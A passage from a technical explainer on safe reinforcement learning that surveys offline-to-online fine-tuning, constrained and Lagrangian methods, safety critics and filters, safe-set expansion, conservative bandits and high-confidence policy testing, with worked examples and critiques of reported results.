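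Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a downward spiral. In its first online episodes, the agent reaches situations the stored data did not cover, where its value estimates are much too low. Each update uses the estimate for the next situation, so the low values spread back to actions the agent had valued correctly. The stored data would keep correcting those values, and the spiral got worse as the researchers removed more of it.

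Their remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), first runs the policy for 5,000 steps without updating it, which gives the agent realistic data about the situations it will meet. The agent then learns with an ordinary online algorithm that has no conservative penalty.

Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into matching holes. The policy trained offline succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, the arm succeeded in all 20. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. They also report that in simulated tasks, WSRL's performance drops at first but recovers quickly.

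### The three regimes

Results like these often conflict. WSRL does much better than a method that learns from scratch with the stored data in one simulated maze, but much worse in a task where a robot hand moves an object. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the outcome depends on whether the policy or the data is better at the start. In the maze, about 10% of the recorded attempts succeed, and a policy trained on them with Cal-QL succeeds about 25% of the time. In the object task, every recorded attempt succeeds, but the policy succeeds only 1% of the time.

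They predicted that methods that preserve the policy would do better when the policy is better than the data, methods that reuse the data would do better when the data is better than the policy, and neither would have an advantage when the two are about equal. They tested this in 63 settings, combining 21 pairs of task and dataset with three ways of training the initial policy, and ran each setting ten times. For each setting, they compared the better of two methods that preserve the policy with the better of two that reuse the data.

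| Better result after fine-tuning | Policy ahead at the start | About equal | Data ahead at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Reusing the data | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 of the 63 settings and the opposite of the result in 3. Preserving the policy would have been the better choice in only 27. When policy and data were about equal, only 2 of 8 predictions were correct, although most of the differences there were small. The success rate also depends on how large a gap counts as a real difference. Li and colleagues used a margin of 5 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, and with a margin of 10 the number of correct predictions falls to 37.

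These predictions concern performance near the end of fine-tuning, so a method can win the comparison after a severe early drop. Li and colleagues also measured the drop itself. These are the averages for the 32 settings in which the policy was ahead at the start:

| Added to plain online learning | Deepest drop in the first 50,000 steps | Highest gain within 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 points | 43 points |
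| Warm-up with the frozen policy | 33 | 47 |
| Penalties from offline learning | 16 | 32 |
| Stored data | 29 | 42 |
| Stored data and penalties | 7 | 27 |
| Stored data, with the network reset | 62 | 40 |

Warm-up led to the largest gain but hardly reduced the drop. Combining stored data with penalties prevented most of the drop but reduced the gain by more than a third. Most designers would choose warm-up in a simulator, but a drop of 33 points might be unacceptable in the hospital regardless of any later gain.

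### Keeping the old policy in play

Another approach lets the old policy do most of the acting at first. In Jump-Start, a frozen policy controls the early part of each episode and the learning policy takes over near the end, when a mistake has less time to lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. The handover gradually moves earlier. Designers have to tune its timing by trial and error, which in the hospital would mean testing different settings on patients. Wang and colleagues' version, Automatic Jump-Start, chooses between the two policies at each step using a running estimate of performance. It did about as well as the tuned version.

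Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tie the learning policy to the old one instead. Their agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]-\beta_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

where the second term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old policy's. The weight β shrinks steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. Keeping it constant also prevented early collapses but often limited later improvement.

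Cho and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated robot tasks, using no stored data and five runs per task. Every method in this table began with a 5,000-step warm-up.

| Average success rate over six tasks | At the start | Largest drop below the start | After 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 46% | 17 points | 96% |
| WSRL | 45% | 37 points | 84% |
| Cal-QL | 44% | 35 points | 69% |
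| CQL | 41% | 39 points | 62% |

In one kitchen task, WSRL's success rate fell from 73% to about 5% before rising to 93%. ANCHOR's fell from 70% to about 55% before rising to 100%.

The comparison probably makes ANCHOR look better than it is, because Cho and colleagues chose its best settings for each task from 18 combinations, while the other methods mostly used published settings. Choosing a checkpoint introduces the same selection bias. Operators of live equipment could not run such a search. ANCHOR also helps little when the old policy hardly ever succeeds, and Cho and colleagues did not test it under hard safety limits or changing conditions.

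Cho and colleagues' experiments also cast some doubt on the explanations based on value estimates alone. Penalizing changes in the estimates slowed those changes, but performance still collapsed. Limiting changes to the policy worked better.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by freezing only part of the agent. Each agent includes a model trained to imitate the behaviour in stored data. If this model keeps training after that data is gone, it imitates the agent's own recent actions instead. The model soon loses what it had learned, and the agent explores less because its actions become less varied. Freezing the model while the value estimates kept learning substantially improved fine-tuning in seven groups of simulated tasks.

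Some methods avoid the drop in the tasks tested so far. De Lara and Shkurti's method, SMAC, changes the offline training so that the value estimates already resemble those that online learning would produce. In all six of their tasks, it switched to online learning without a drop. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) also reports a switch without loss of performance, though with only three runs for each group of tasks.

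When performance does drop, the drop may be short. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long its agents took to return to their starting level in 24 runs with simulated robots. The median was 12,000 steps, and the slowest took 38,000. For a controller that acts ten times a second, those figures equal 20 minutes and just over an hour. The paper still recommends keeping the old policy as a fallback during early fine-tuning.

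The same paper shows that the best policy to restart learning from depends on whether the task has changed. The researchers compared cautious policies, which stay close to what the data covered, with optimistic ones, which favour high predicted rewards. When the task stayed the same, the cautious policies averaged 86 points after fine-tuning and the optimistic ones 57. When the researchers changed the gravity, friction and rewards, the cautious policies averaged 34 and the optimistic ones 68. A policy chosen for safe use while frozen may therefore be a poor starting point for adapting to new conditions.

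### Going back to an earlier version

Operators can also accept that some updates will go wrong and undo them. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, propose a method of the same name that works as follows:

1. Train the agent for 30 episodes.
2. Freeze the network, run 20 test episodes and save the policy with its returns.
3. Compare each of the 20 returns with each of the 20 returns of an earlier checkpoint, which makes 400 pairs, and calculate the share that the current policy wins. Repeat this for every earlier checkpoint.
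4. If the lowest share is below 10%, go back to the checkpoint that beat the current policy by the widest margin. Otherwise, continue training.

Tests of Ctrl-Z used six simulated robot tasks, with the algorithm's settings randomly changed by up to 50% to make training less stable. Ctrl-Z improved performance in five of the six tasks with DDPG, an algorithm prone to instability, but made little difference with the steadier TD3.

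The tests take up 40% of all episodes, although the agent also learns from them. They detect only large declines. Suppose that after an update, the policy fails completely in half of its episodes and does as well as before in the rest. It still wins about a quarter of the pairs against an earlier version that was as good as the policy before the update, so the agent keeps it. The policy would have to fail in about 80% of its episodes before its share of wins fell to 10%.

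A test on 20 episodes could not reliably detect rare failures, according to the 3/*n* rule. Going back to an earlier policy also restores only the network's weights, so if a robot breaks its arm in one of the 30 training episodes, the earlier policy would be controlling a robot with a broken arm.

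## Can hard limits keep an agent safe while it explores?

Restoring an earlier policy cannot repair a broken robot arm, so many researchers try to prevent such accidents by giving the agent a limit. They usually state the task as a constrained decision problem. At each step, the agent receives a constraint cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The designers set a limit *d*, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within it:

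$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here *J*ᵣ(π) is the expected return of policy π and *J*꜀(π) is its expected total cost over an episode. A limit on cost lets designers specify how many collisions they will accept. If they subtracted the cost from the reward instead, they would have to decide how much reward to deduct for each collision.

The limit applies to the average cost over episodes. Suppose *d* is 25 and a policy's cost is 0 in nine out of ten episodes and 240 in the other. Its average cost is 24, so it meets the limit, although the average over its worst 10% of episodes is 240.

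### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty that changes during training. A number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets the penalty for each unit of cost. It starts at 0, and training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Raise λ if the cost was above the limit and lower it if the cost was below: λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*꜀ − *d*)), where η is a small step size.
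3. Update the policy to increase *J*ᵣ − λ*J*꜀.

The penalty lags behind the cost because λ adds up past excesses over the limit. It starts rising only after the agent has broken the limit, and it keeps rising until the cost is back within the limit. The penalty is then at its highest, so the cost keeps falling below the limit.

A simple model shows the result. Suppose that each policy update changes the cost by 10 × (1 − λ). With λ at 0, the pursuit of reward raises the cost by 10 per round. With λ at 1, reward and penalty balance, and above 1 the cost falls. If the cost starts at 5, the limit is 25 and η is 0.02, training goes as follows:

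| Round | Cost | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 43 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 47 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 35 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 15 | 1.79 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 17 | 26 | 0.01 |

The cycle then repeats. The cost averages almost exactly 25 over a cycle but exceeds the limit in six of the 13 rounds. If the operators froze the policy after round 13, its cost would be 3, and tests of it would not reveal that earlier rounds had exceeded the limit.

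*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of oscillation in a simulated four-legged robot trained under a speed limit. The robot's cost rose and fell around the limit in two simulators.

A refinement called the PID Lagrangian, based on industrial controllers, sets λ from the current excess, the sum of past excesses and the latest rise in cost. The ordinary method uses only the sum. If λ in the example also includes 0.05 times the current excess, the cost peaks at 38 instead of 47 and settles near 25 by about round 10. The total excess in the first 16 rounds falls from 100 to about 53. Some excess remains because λ still stays at 0 until the agent exceeds the limit.

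### Meeting the limit at the end and throughout

When an agent learns live rather than in a simulator, every episode matters, including the training episodes that tests of the final policy don't cover. Tomilin and colleagues therefore measured performance both during training and in the final policy, using CRAX, a benchmark of eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They set a cost limit of 25 per episode and compared seven methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, with ten runs per setting.

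Their measure of harm during training is cumulative violation:

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\left(C(t)-d,\,0\right)dt$$

Here *C*(*t*) is the cost of an episode after *t* steps of training, and training runs from *T*₀ to *T*₁. A value of 0 means the cost never exceeded the limit, and a value of 0.5 means the excess averaged half the limit. Episodes below the limit do not offset those above it. In the model above, the first 16 rounds have a cumulative violation of 0.25, even though the average cost over those rounds is below the limit.

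The next table compares the final policies in all 24 settings and in the easiest version of one task, in which a simulated humanoid has to run forward without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues reported violations during training for only four of the methods.

| Method | How it treats the cost | Settings within the limit at the end | Humanoid: final return | Humanoid: final cost | Humanoid: over the limit in training? |
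|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 of 24 | 5,376 | 1,153 | Not reported |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 2,221 | 1 | Not reported |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian | 23 | 2,443 | 12 | Yes |
| PPOPID | PID Lagrangian | 19 | 2,416 | 14 | Yes |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the agent's input | 6 | 2,867 | 481 | Not reported |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 17 | 1,626 | 19 | Yes |
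| FOCOPS | Bounds the expected cost and keeps each update small | 20 | 228 | 3 | No |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 2,824 | 29 | Not reported |

PPOLag has the best record at the end of training, with only one miss, a cost of 25.3. It often earned less reward as a result. In the middle version of a navigation task, it earned 17 points, against 73 for FOCOPS. All but one of the nine misses by PPOPID and FOCOPS were by less than 2 points, so the counts exaggerate the differences between these methods.

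On the humanoid task, all four methods with training records met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS stayed within the limit, but it barely learned the task (its return was 228), and a robot that hardly moves is unlikely to break a speed limit. A single real robot would need about 87 days to take 500 million steps at the simulated robot's pace of one decision every 0.015 seconds.

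Across the tasks, P3O reached good rewards fastest on average but also had the highest cumulative violation in every task but one. In every task where PPOPID or PPOLag violated the limit, PPOPID violated it less, as its design would suggest. All four methods exceeded the limit noticeably in two tasks, pushing a block among hazards and circling inside a boundary. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. None of the four ever exceeded the limit in two other tasks, but even ordinary PPO ended within it there, so the constraint hardly tested the methods.

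A stricter limit reduces reward. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPOLag's limit from 25 to 15, its return fell by much more than it rose when they raised the limit to 35. A lower limit leaves some room for overshoot, but the penalty still responds only to costs that have already occurred. Preventing a particular harmful action requires a check before the agent takes it.

### Vetoing actions with a learned safety critic

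A safety critic is a network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, used one to screen actions during training:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates its probability of failure.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the policy proposes another action, for up to 100 proposals.
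4. If none passes, the agent takes the proposal with the lowest estimate, even though it is above the threshold.

The veto is not absolute, because the agent always has to act. The method needs only a signal from the environment when a failure occurs, not a map or physical model.

A new critic has been trained on few failures, so it could easily rate a dangerous action as safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore trained it to overestimate risk by reversing the sign of the penalty in conservative Q-learning. The penalty then raises the estimated risk of the actions the policy prefers, unless the stored experience shows that they are safe.

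Even an accurate critic leaves considerable risk over a long episode. Suppose that 2% of the policy's proposals would cause an immediate failure, and that the critic catches 95% of these without vetoing any safe action. About one executed action in 1,000 would still cause a failure, so an episode of 500 steps would have about a 40% chance of failing. Without the critic, failure would be almost certain.

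Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps and making a four-legged robot walk. It cut the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. The agent still failed quite a few times when they set the permitted failure rate to zero, mostly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. They note that an agent with only a failure signal to learn from has to fail a few times.

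They also proved a bound on the probability of failure after each policy update:

$$P(\text{failure})\le\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\right)$$

In this formula, χ is the permitted failure rate, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later events less weight. The fraction inside the brackets depends on δ, the permitted size of an update, and on ε꜀, the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it adds about 1,400 × ε꜀ to the bound. A change in risk of one in 1,000 adds more than 1, so the bound is not useful unless the critic's overestimate offsets it.

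A second theorem limits the total number of failures. If the designers lower the permitted failure rate over time in the right way, the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Training four times as long would then, at most, roughly double the total.

### Why learned cost estimates are too low

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found a systematic error in how agents estimate cost. When an agent has exceeded its limit, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, and that action often looks cheap only because of an error in its estimate:

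$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a\left(Q_C(s,a)+\text{noise}\right)\right]\le\min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

Here *Q*꜀(*s*, *a*) is the true cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 6.9. The same selection effect inflates the test score of the best of many checkpoints. In a cost estimate, the error also spreads back to earlier actions, so the agent underestimates their costs too.

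To check this, Gao and colleagues compared the agents' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 actual episodes. Two standard methods, including the PID Lagrangian, consistently underestimated the cost.

Their remedy, MICE, remembers the unsafe states that the agent visited in the previous round of training and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2+0.001}}$$

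Here ℓᵢ is the distance from the current state to the i-th of the ten nearest states in the memory. Before rescaling, the extra cost is about 3.2 if all ten distances are 0, 0.95 if they are 0.1 and 0.1 if they are 1. A factor that changes during training then rescales this extra cost according to how far the estimates are from the observed costs.

MICE corrects the cost estimates used in policy updates and does not veto actions. In four simulated running tasks with speed limits, average cost stayed below the limit throughout training. In four navigation tasks, MICE reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Adding a constant to the estimates instead worked less well. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so it matters where the extra cost applies.

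The memory only helps the agent avoid hazards similar to those it has already met. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it with recorded data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive.

### Filtering actions with a known model

Designers who know how a system behaves can block dangerous actions without waiting for a failure. A safety filter, or shield, sits between the policy and the equipment. It uses a model to predict what the proposed action would do in the current state, and replaces the action if the predicted result is unsafe.

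In cliff walking, a filter with a map of the grid could replace every step into the cliff with the agent's preferred move. The agent would then never fall, and with ε = 0.1 its average return on the edge path would be about −14 instead of −50. If the map left out one cliff square, the agent would fall there about once in 40 passes. Hamadanian and colleagues similarly relied on knowledge of the system for their server queue fallback, whose designers knew that turning copying off would shorten the queues.

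Looking one step ahead is not enough for a moving vehicle. A car at 20 metres per second whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can save it. The filter therefore has to keep the car in a control-invariant set, a set of states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set. For this car, the set contains every combination of distance *x* and speed *v* for which

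$$x\ge\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where *b* is the braking strength. The filter lets the agent try any speed it likes as long as the car can still stop in time.

The guarantee depends on *b*. If rain reduces the braking strength from 5 to 3 while the filter still assumes 5, it allows the car to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres from the wall. Even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at about 12.6 metres per second. To be safe, designers can assume weaker brakes, but this restricts what the agent can try. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that most filters rely on limits written by people, which are usually too restrictive.

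ATACOM is a filter for robots that reduces this problem by adjusting actions instead of blocking them. Designers express each limit as a function *k*(*s*) that must stay at or below zero, such as the distance by which a robot arm reaches beyond a table. The filter then calculates how fast an action *u* would change that function:

$$\dot{k}=J_k(s)\left[f(s)+G(s)u\right]$$

In this formula, *f* is how the robot moves without any action, *G* is the effect of the action, and *J*ₖ is how sensitive the limit is to a change in the robot's state. As the robot nears the limit, the filter shrinks the part of the action that points towards it and leaves the part that runs alongside it unchanged.

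The original version of the filter also shrank movements away from the limit, which made it hard for a robot near the limit to move away. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the filter so that it acts only when the action would bring the robot closer to the limit. They tested it in simulation on robots that play air hockey and on a drone that follows a target around a pillar, with 15 runs per method.

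The new version learned faster than the original in all of these tasks. It broke the limits somewhat more often in the first rounds of training but generally as often or less afterwards, and violations were close to zero with both versions. An agent without a filter still broke the limits at the end of training in the drone task and in one version of air hockey. With a full robot arm, the unfiltered agent could not learn to play, so a filter does not always slow learning.

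In theory, the filter prevents every violation if the model and the limits are perfect. For the full robot arm, the researchers used a model that left out the motor forces and the low-level controller, and they warn that fast movements may therefore cause small violations.

Magliano and colleagues also tested a variant for cases in which designers cannot write the limits as formulas. This variant learns the limits from data, including some it collects in a warm-up phase without constraints. One version that skipped the warm-up and used a fixed safety margin had fewer violations than the others, mostly because it spent less time exploring without protection.

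### Expanding outward from a known safe set

Designers can start the agent in a small area they know to be safe and let it extend that area, instead of modelling the whole system. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, works this way. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that SafeOpt estimates a range for the safety of each untested option and tries only those that are safe with high probability. It assumes that the agent can jump to any option, whereas a vehicle also needs a safe route to each option and back.

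Their own algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, is for agents that move from state to state. It certifies a new state *s* if a state *s′* that is already in the safe set meets this condition:

$$l(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ge h$$

Here *l*(*s′*) is the lowest plausible safety value of *s′*, *h* is the lowest acceptable value, and *L* is the most that safety can change over one unit of distance. The agent may enter the new state only if it can get there from the safe set and return. It then takes measurements at the edge of the set, where its knowledge is weakest, and repeats the process.

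Murali and colleagues simulated a rover on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe. They measured safety as minus the tangent of the slope, so the acceptable minimum was about −0.55, and they assumed that this value changes by at most *L* = 0.08 between neighbouring squares. If the rover's current square is known to slope by at most 22 degrees, a value of −0.40, the next square can be no worse than −0.48, or about 26 degrees, so it is safe. The calculation fails at a sharp crater rim, where the slope might jump from 22 to 35 degrees between neighbouring squares.

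| Mars simulation | CoLSafe-MDP | Older method (SNO-MDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 seconds | 10.73 seconds |

A difference of one violation is too small to show that the new method is safer. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states, against 674 for the older method, but 1,979 cannot be a count of squares because the map has only 1,600. With their settings, the theoretical guarantee allows up to a 5% chance that a run includes a violation. It also assumes an exact model of where each action will take the rover.

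Yang and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their method starts with a rough model that lists several possible results for each action, and it works as follows:

1. Find the largest zone in which the agent can always stay safe, whichever of the listed results occurs.
2. Explore inside that zone and replace each list with the result that actually occurred.
3. Use these results to rule out possibilities outside the zone, on the assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar results.
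4. Repeat until the zone stops growing.

The method had no violations in three small simulated control tasks. The zone it found covered all of the true safe zone in the simplest task, 96% in a steering task and 52% in a pendulum task. How far it got depended heavily on what it knew at the start. In the simplest task, the results of actions really could differ by up to 1.73 times the difference between the situations, and Yang and colleagues varied both this constant and the region in which the model was exact:

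| Starting knowledge | Share of the true safe zone reached |
|---|---|
| Exact model in a small region, constant set to 1.73 | 100% |
| Same region, constant set to 1.90 | 100% |
| Same region, constant set to 2.00 | 1.08% |
| Exact model for one state and action only, constant set to 1.73 | 0.04% |

With a constant of 2.00, the method was too cautious to expand. A value below 1.73 would have been worse, because the agent could have ruled out results that were possible and certified dangerous actions as safe. The usable range was therefore narrow. The researchers also built the starting model around the true results, which designers of a real system would not know. The amount of computation grows steeply with the number of states and actions, so the method currently suits only small problems.

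### What the agent cannot find out safely

Each of these methods needs something that safe exploration alone cannot provide. A filter needs a model, expansion needs a safe starting set and a limit on how quickly conditions change, and a critic needs examples of failure.

The reason is that an agent can't learn anything certain from experience about an action it has never tried. Cohen and colleagues' trap theorem rests on the same fact. An agent that must never fail therefore has to avoid any untried action, even a harmless one, until someone has shown that it isn't fatal. Yang and colleagues conclude that safe exploration is almost impossible in a completely unknown environment.

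Designers can check their assumptions against data, but the data usually come from places that were already safe. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the constant in their method from the largest differences in recorded data. A rover that had recorded only a flat plain would estimate a small constant and could certify the first square of a crater wall as safe.

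## Can an agent be kept from doing worse than the system it replaces?

A learning agent often replaces a system that already works. That system's trusted way of acting is called the baseline policy. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out that companies usually have plenty of data from their current strategy, so they know roughly how well it performs. They can then require a learning agent to perform no more than a fixed margin below it.

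### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that earns money from clicks on its website. It would like an agent to try new page designs, but it cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. For a repeated choice among options, they write this requirement as

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{A_s}\ge(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\quad\text{for every }t$$

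The left side is the sum of the average rewards of the options the agent has chosen so far. On the right, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the share of it the company is willing to lose. The agent's budget is the left side minus the right.

A baseline that succeeds 90% of the time would average 900 successes over 1,000 rounds. With an α of 0.05, the agent must reach 855, so it can lose up to 45 successes. If an untested option always fails, each trial loses 0.9 successes on average, so the agent can try it at most 50 times in those 1,000 rounds.

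The agent can't start with a trial, because a failing trial in the first round would leave it with an expected total of 0 when it needs 0.855. Each round with the baseline adds 0.045 to the budget and each failing trial takes away 0.855, so the agent has to use the baseline 19 times before its first trial.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, makes this decision in every round:

1. Find the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB does.
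2. Add up the lowest plausible average rewards of all past choices and of this option.
3. If the total meets the requirement, take the option. Otherwise, take the baseline.

The lowest plausible reward of a new option is 0 at first, so the agent counts its early trials against its budget as if they had all failed. Good results raise this estimate for past trials as well as future ones, which frees some of the budget, but this takes many trials. If a new option succeeds in 95 of its first 100 trials, the simplest confidence bound in the paper still puts its lowest plausible success rate at 0.37.

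The next table shows how many baseline rounds an agent needs before it can stop using the baseline permanently. The agent has one new option, whose observed success rate stays at 0.95, and uses that bound at 95% confidence.

| α | Added to the budget per baseline round | Baseline rounds needed in total | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 890 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 2,930 | 147 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 26,600 | 1,330 |

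Without the requirement, this agent would choose the better option from the start, so the requirement causes the entire loss. A tighter bound, designed for options that either succeed or fail, would reduce that loss.

In general, Wu and colleagues proved that regret over *n* rounds with *K* alternatives is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where *L* is a factor that grows very slowly. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is what the requirement adds. A cruder plan, which uses only the baseline until the budget covers all future exploration, multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀) instead, or 22 in the example. Wu and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can avoid the added term in the worst case, apart from the factor *L*. In their simulations, a rival algorithm that had to meet the requirement only in the last round had low regret,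 but it explored so much at the start that it broke the requirement in early rounds.

The guarantee covers the average rewards of the agent's choices, so actual results can be worse. Even an agent that uses only the baseline has a 7% chance of 85 or fewer successes in the first 100 rounds, below the required 85.5.

### When the baseline cannot repair the damage

Going back to the baseline always rebuilds a bandit agent's budget, but it may not do so for an agent whose actions have lasting effects. For example, if a shop's agent has let the stock run out, the old ordering rule will also lose sales until new deliveries arrive.

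Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to such problems in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They first considered a requirement on the rewards the agent actually receives, but rejected it because even the best possible policy could break it through bad luck. The requirement they adopted compares expected rewards, given the policies the agent has used.

The agent learns a model of its environment, with a margin of error. Before each new stretch of activity, it finds the most promising policy and estimates the lowest reward that policy could receive within that margin. It makes the same estimate for the exploratory policies it has already used. If the total might fall short, it runs the baseline.

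The number of steps the agent spends following the baseline can grow with the square root of the total, whereas in a bandit problem it stays below a constant. Regret still grows at the same rate as without the requirement. The proof assumes ergodicity, so it doesn't cover environments where the agent can get trapped.

Garcelon and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated store with room for six items, where it chose how many to order each month. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per month and the best policy 0.603. In 100 runs, the agent never broke the requirement, while the same algorithm without the requirement broke it often in the first 15,000 months. The conservative agent began by following the baseline and took longer to perform well. Each run lasted 70,000 months, or more than 5,800 years, so a real shop would have to learn from much less experience.

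### Testing a new policy on old data

Operators can also evaluate a new policy before it takes a single action. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed this procedure:

1. Use a fifth of the recorded episodes to choose one new policy.
2. Use the remaining episodes to estimate its average return.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on that average, usually at 95%.
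4. Deploy the policy if the bound is at least as high as the baseline's performance. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

Separate test data prevents the selection error that inflates the score of the best checkpoint. The estimate in step 2 relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

$$\text{weighted return}=R\times\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

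Here *R* is the episode's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each fraction is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy was twice as likely to take the recorded action at each of three steps, the episode's return is multiplied by eight.

In a task where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, Thomas and colleagues approved an improvement after 900 episodes using their most rigorous bound. With an approximate bound based on resampling the data, they needed as few as 50 episodes when they applied the procedure repeatedly. The permitted error rate was 5%, but they wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in this task, and never in a grid world or in a simulation based on real advertising data.

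But these were short tasks, and the weights become unmanageable in long ones. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one prefers the first 90% of the time. The average squared weight is then 1.64 to the power of the number of steps. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of episodes by this figure shows how many episodes of the new policy the data are worth:

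| Steps per episode | Average squared weight | What 100,000 old episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 8,400 |
| 10 | 141 | 710 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 5 |
| 50 | 55 billion | Less than 1 |

In a companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas and colleagues applied several bounds to 100,000 episodes of a 20-step version of the car task. The true average had to lie between 0 and 1, and the estimate was 0.191. A single weighted return could in theory have reached about 2.5 billion, although the largest in the data was 316. A standard bound depends on the theoretical maximum, so it showed only that the average was at least −5,831,000. Their own method gave a lower bound of 0.154. It cuts off very large weighted returns, here at about 100, and the bound stays valid because this can only lower the average. The cut-off removes the need to know the maximum, but the estimate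 is still weak if very few episodes are informative.

Old data also contain little evidence about actions the old policy rarely took. If doctors gave a drug to one patient in 1,000 and the new policy would give it to everyone, 10,000 records include about ten useful cases, each with a weight of 1,000. If no patient received the drug, the method in effect counts its results as zero. The bound is still valid, but the new policy will probably fail the test even if the drug is excellent.

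Such failures leave the baseline in place, so they prevent improvement without causing harm. Repeated testing is more dangerous. The 2015 paper put the chance of approving at least one bad policy over several rounds at no more than 2δ, where δ is the permitted error rate of one test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to *k*δ for *k* rounds. At 5% per test, the limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after 20, when it no longer guarantees anything. Testing at 0.5% would lower the ten-round limit to 5%, but each test would need more data.

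*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies such a test to self-driving cars and makes each approved policy the baseline for the next. The expected result is a steady rise in performance. The correction matters here too, because one wrongly approved policy would lower the standard for later ones. All these tests also depend on conditions staying the same, so a policy that passes a test on last year's records may do worse than the baseline this year.

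### Exploring with several approved policies

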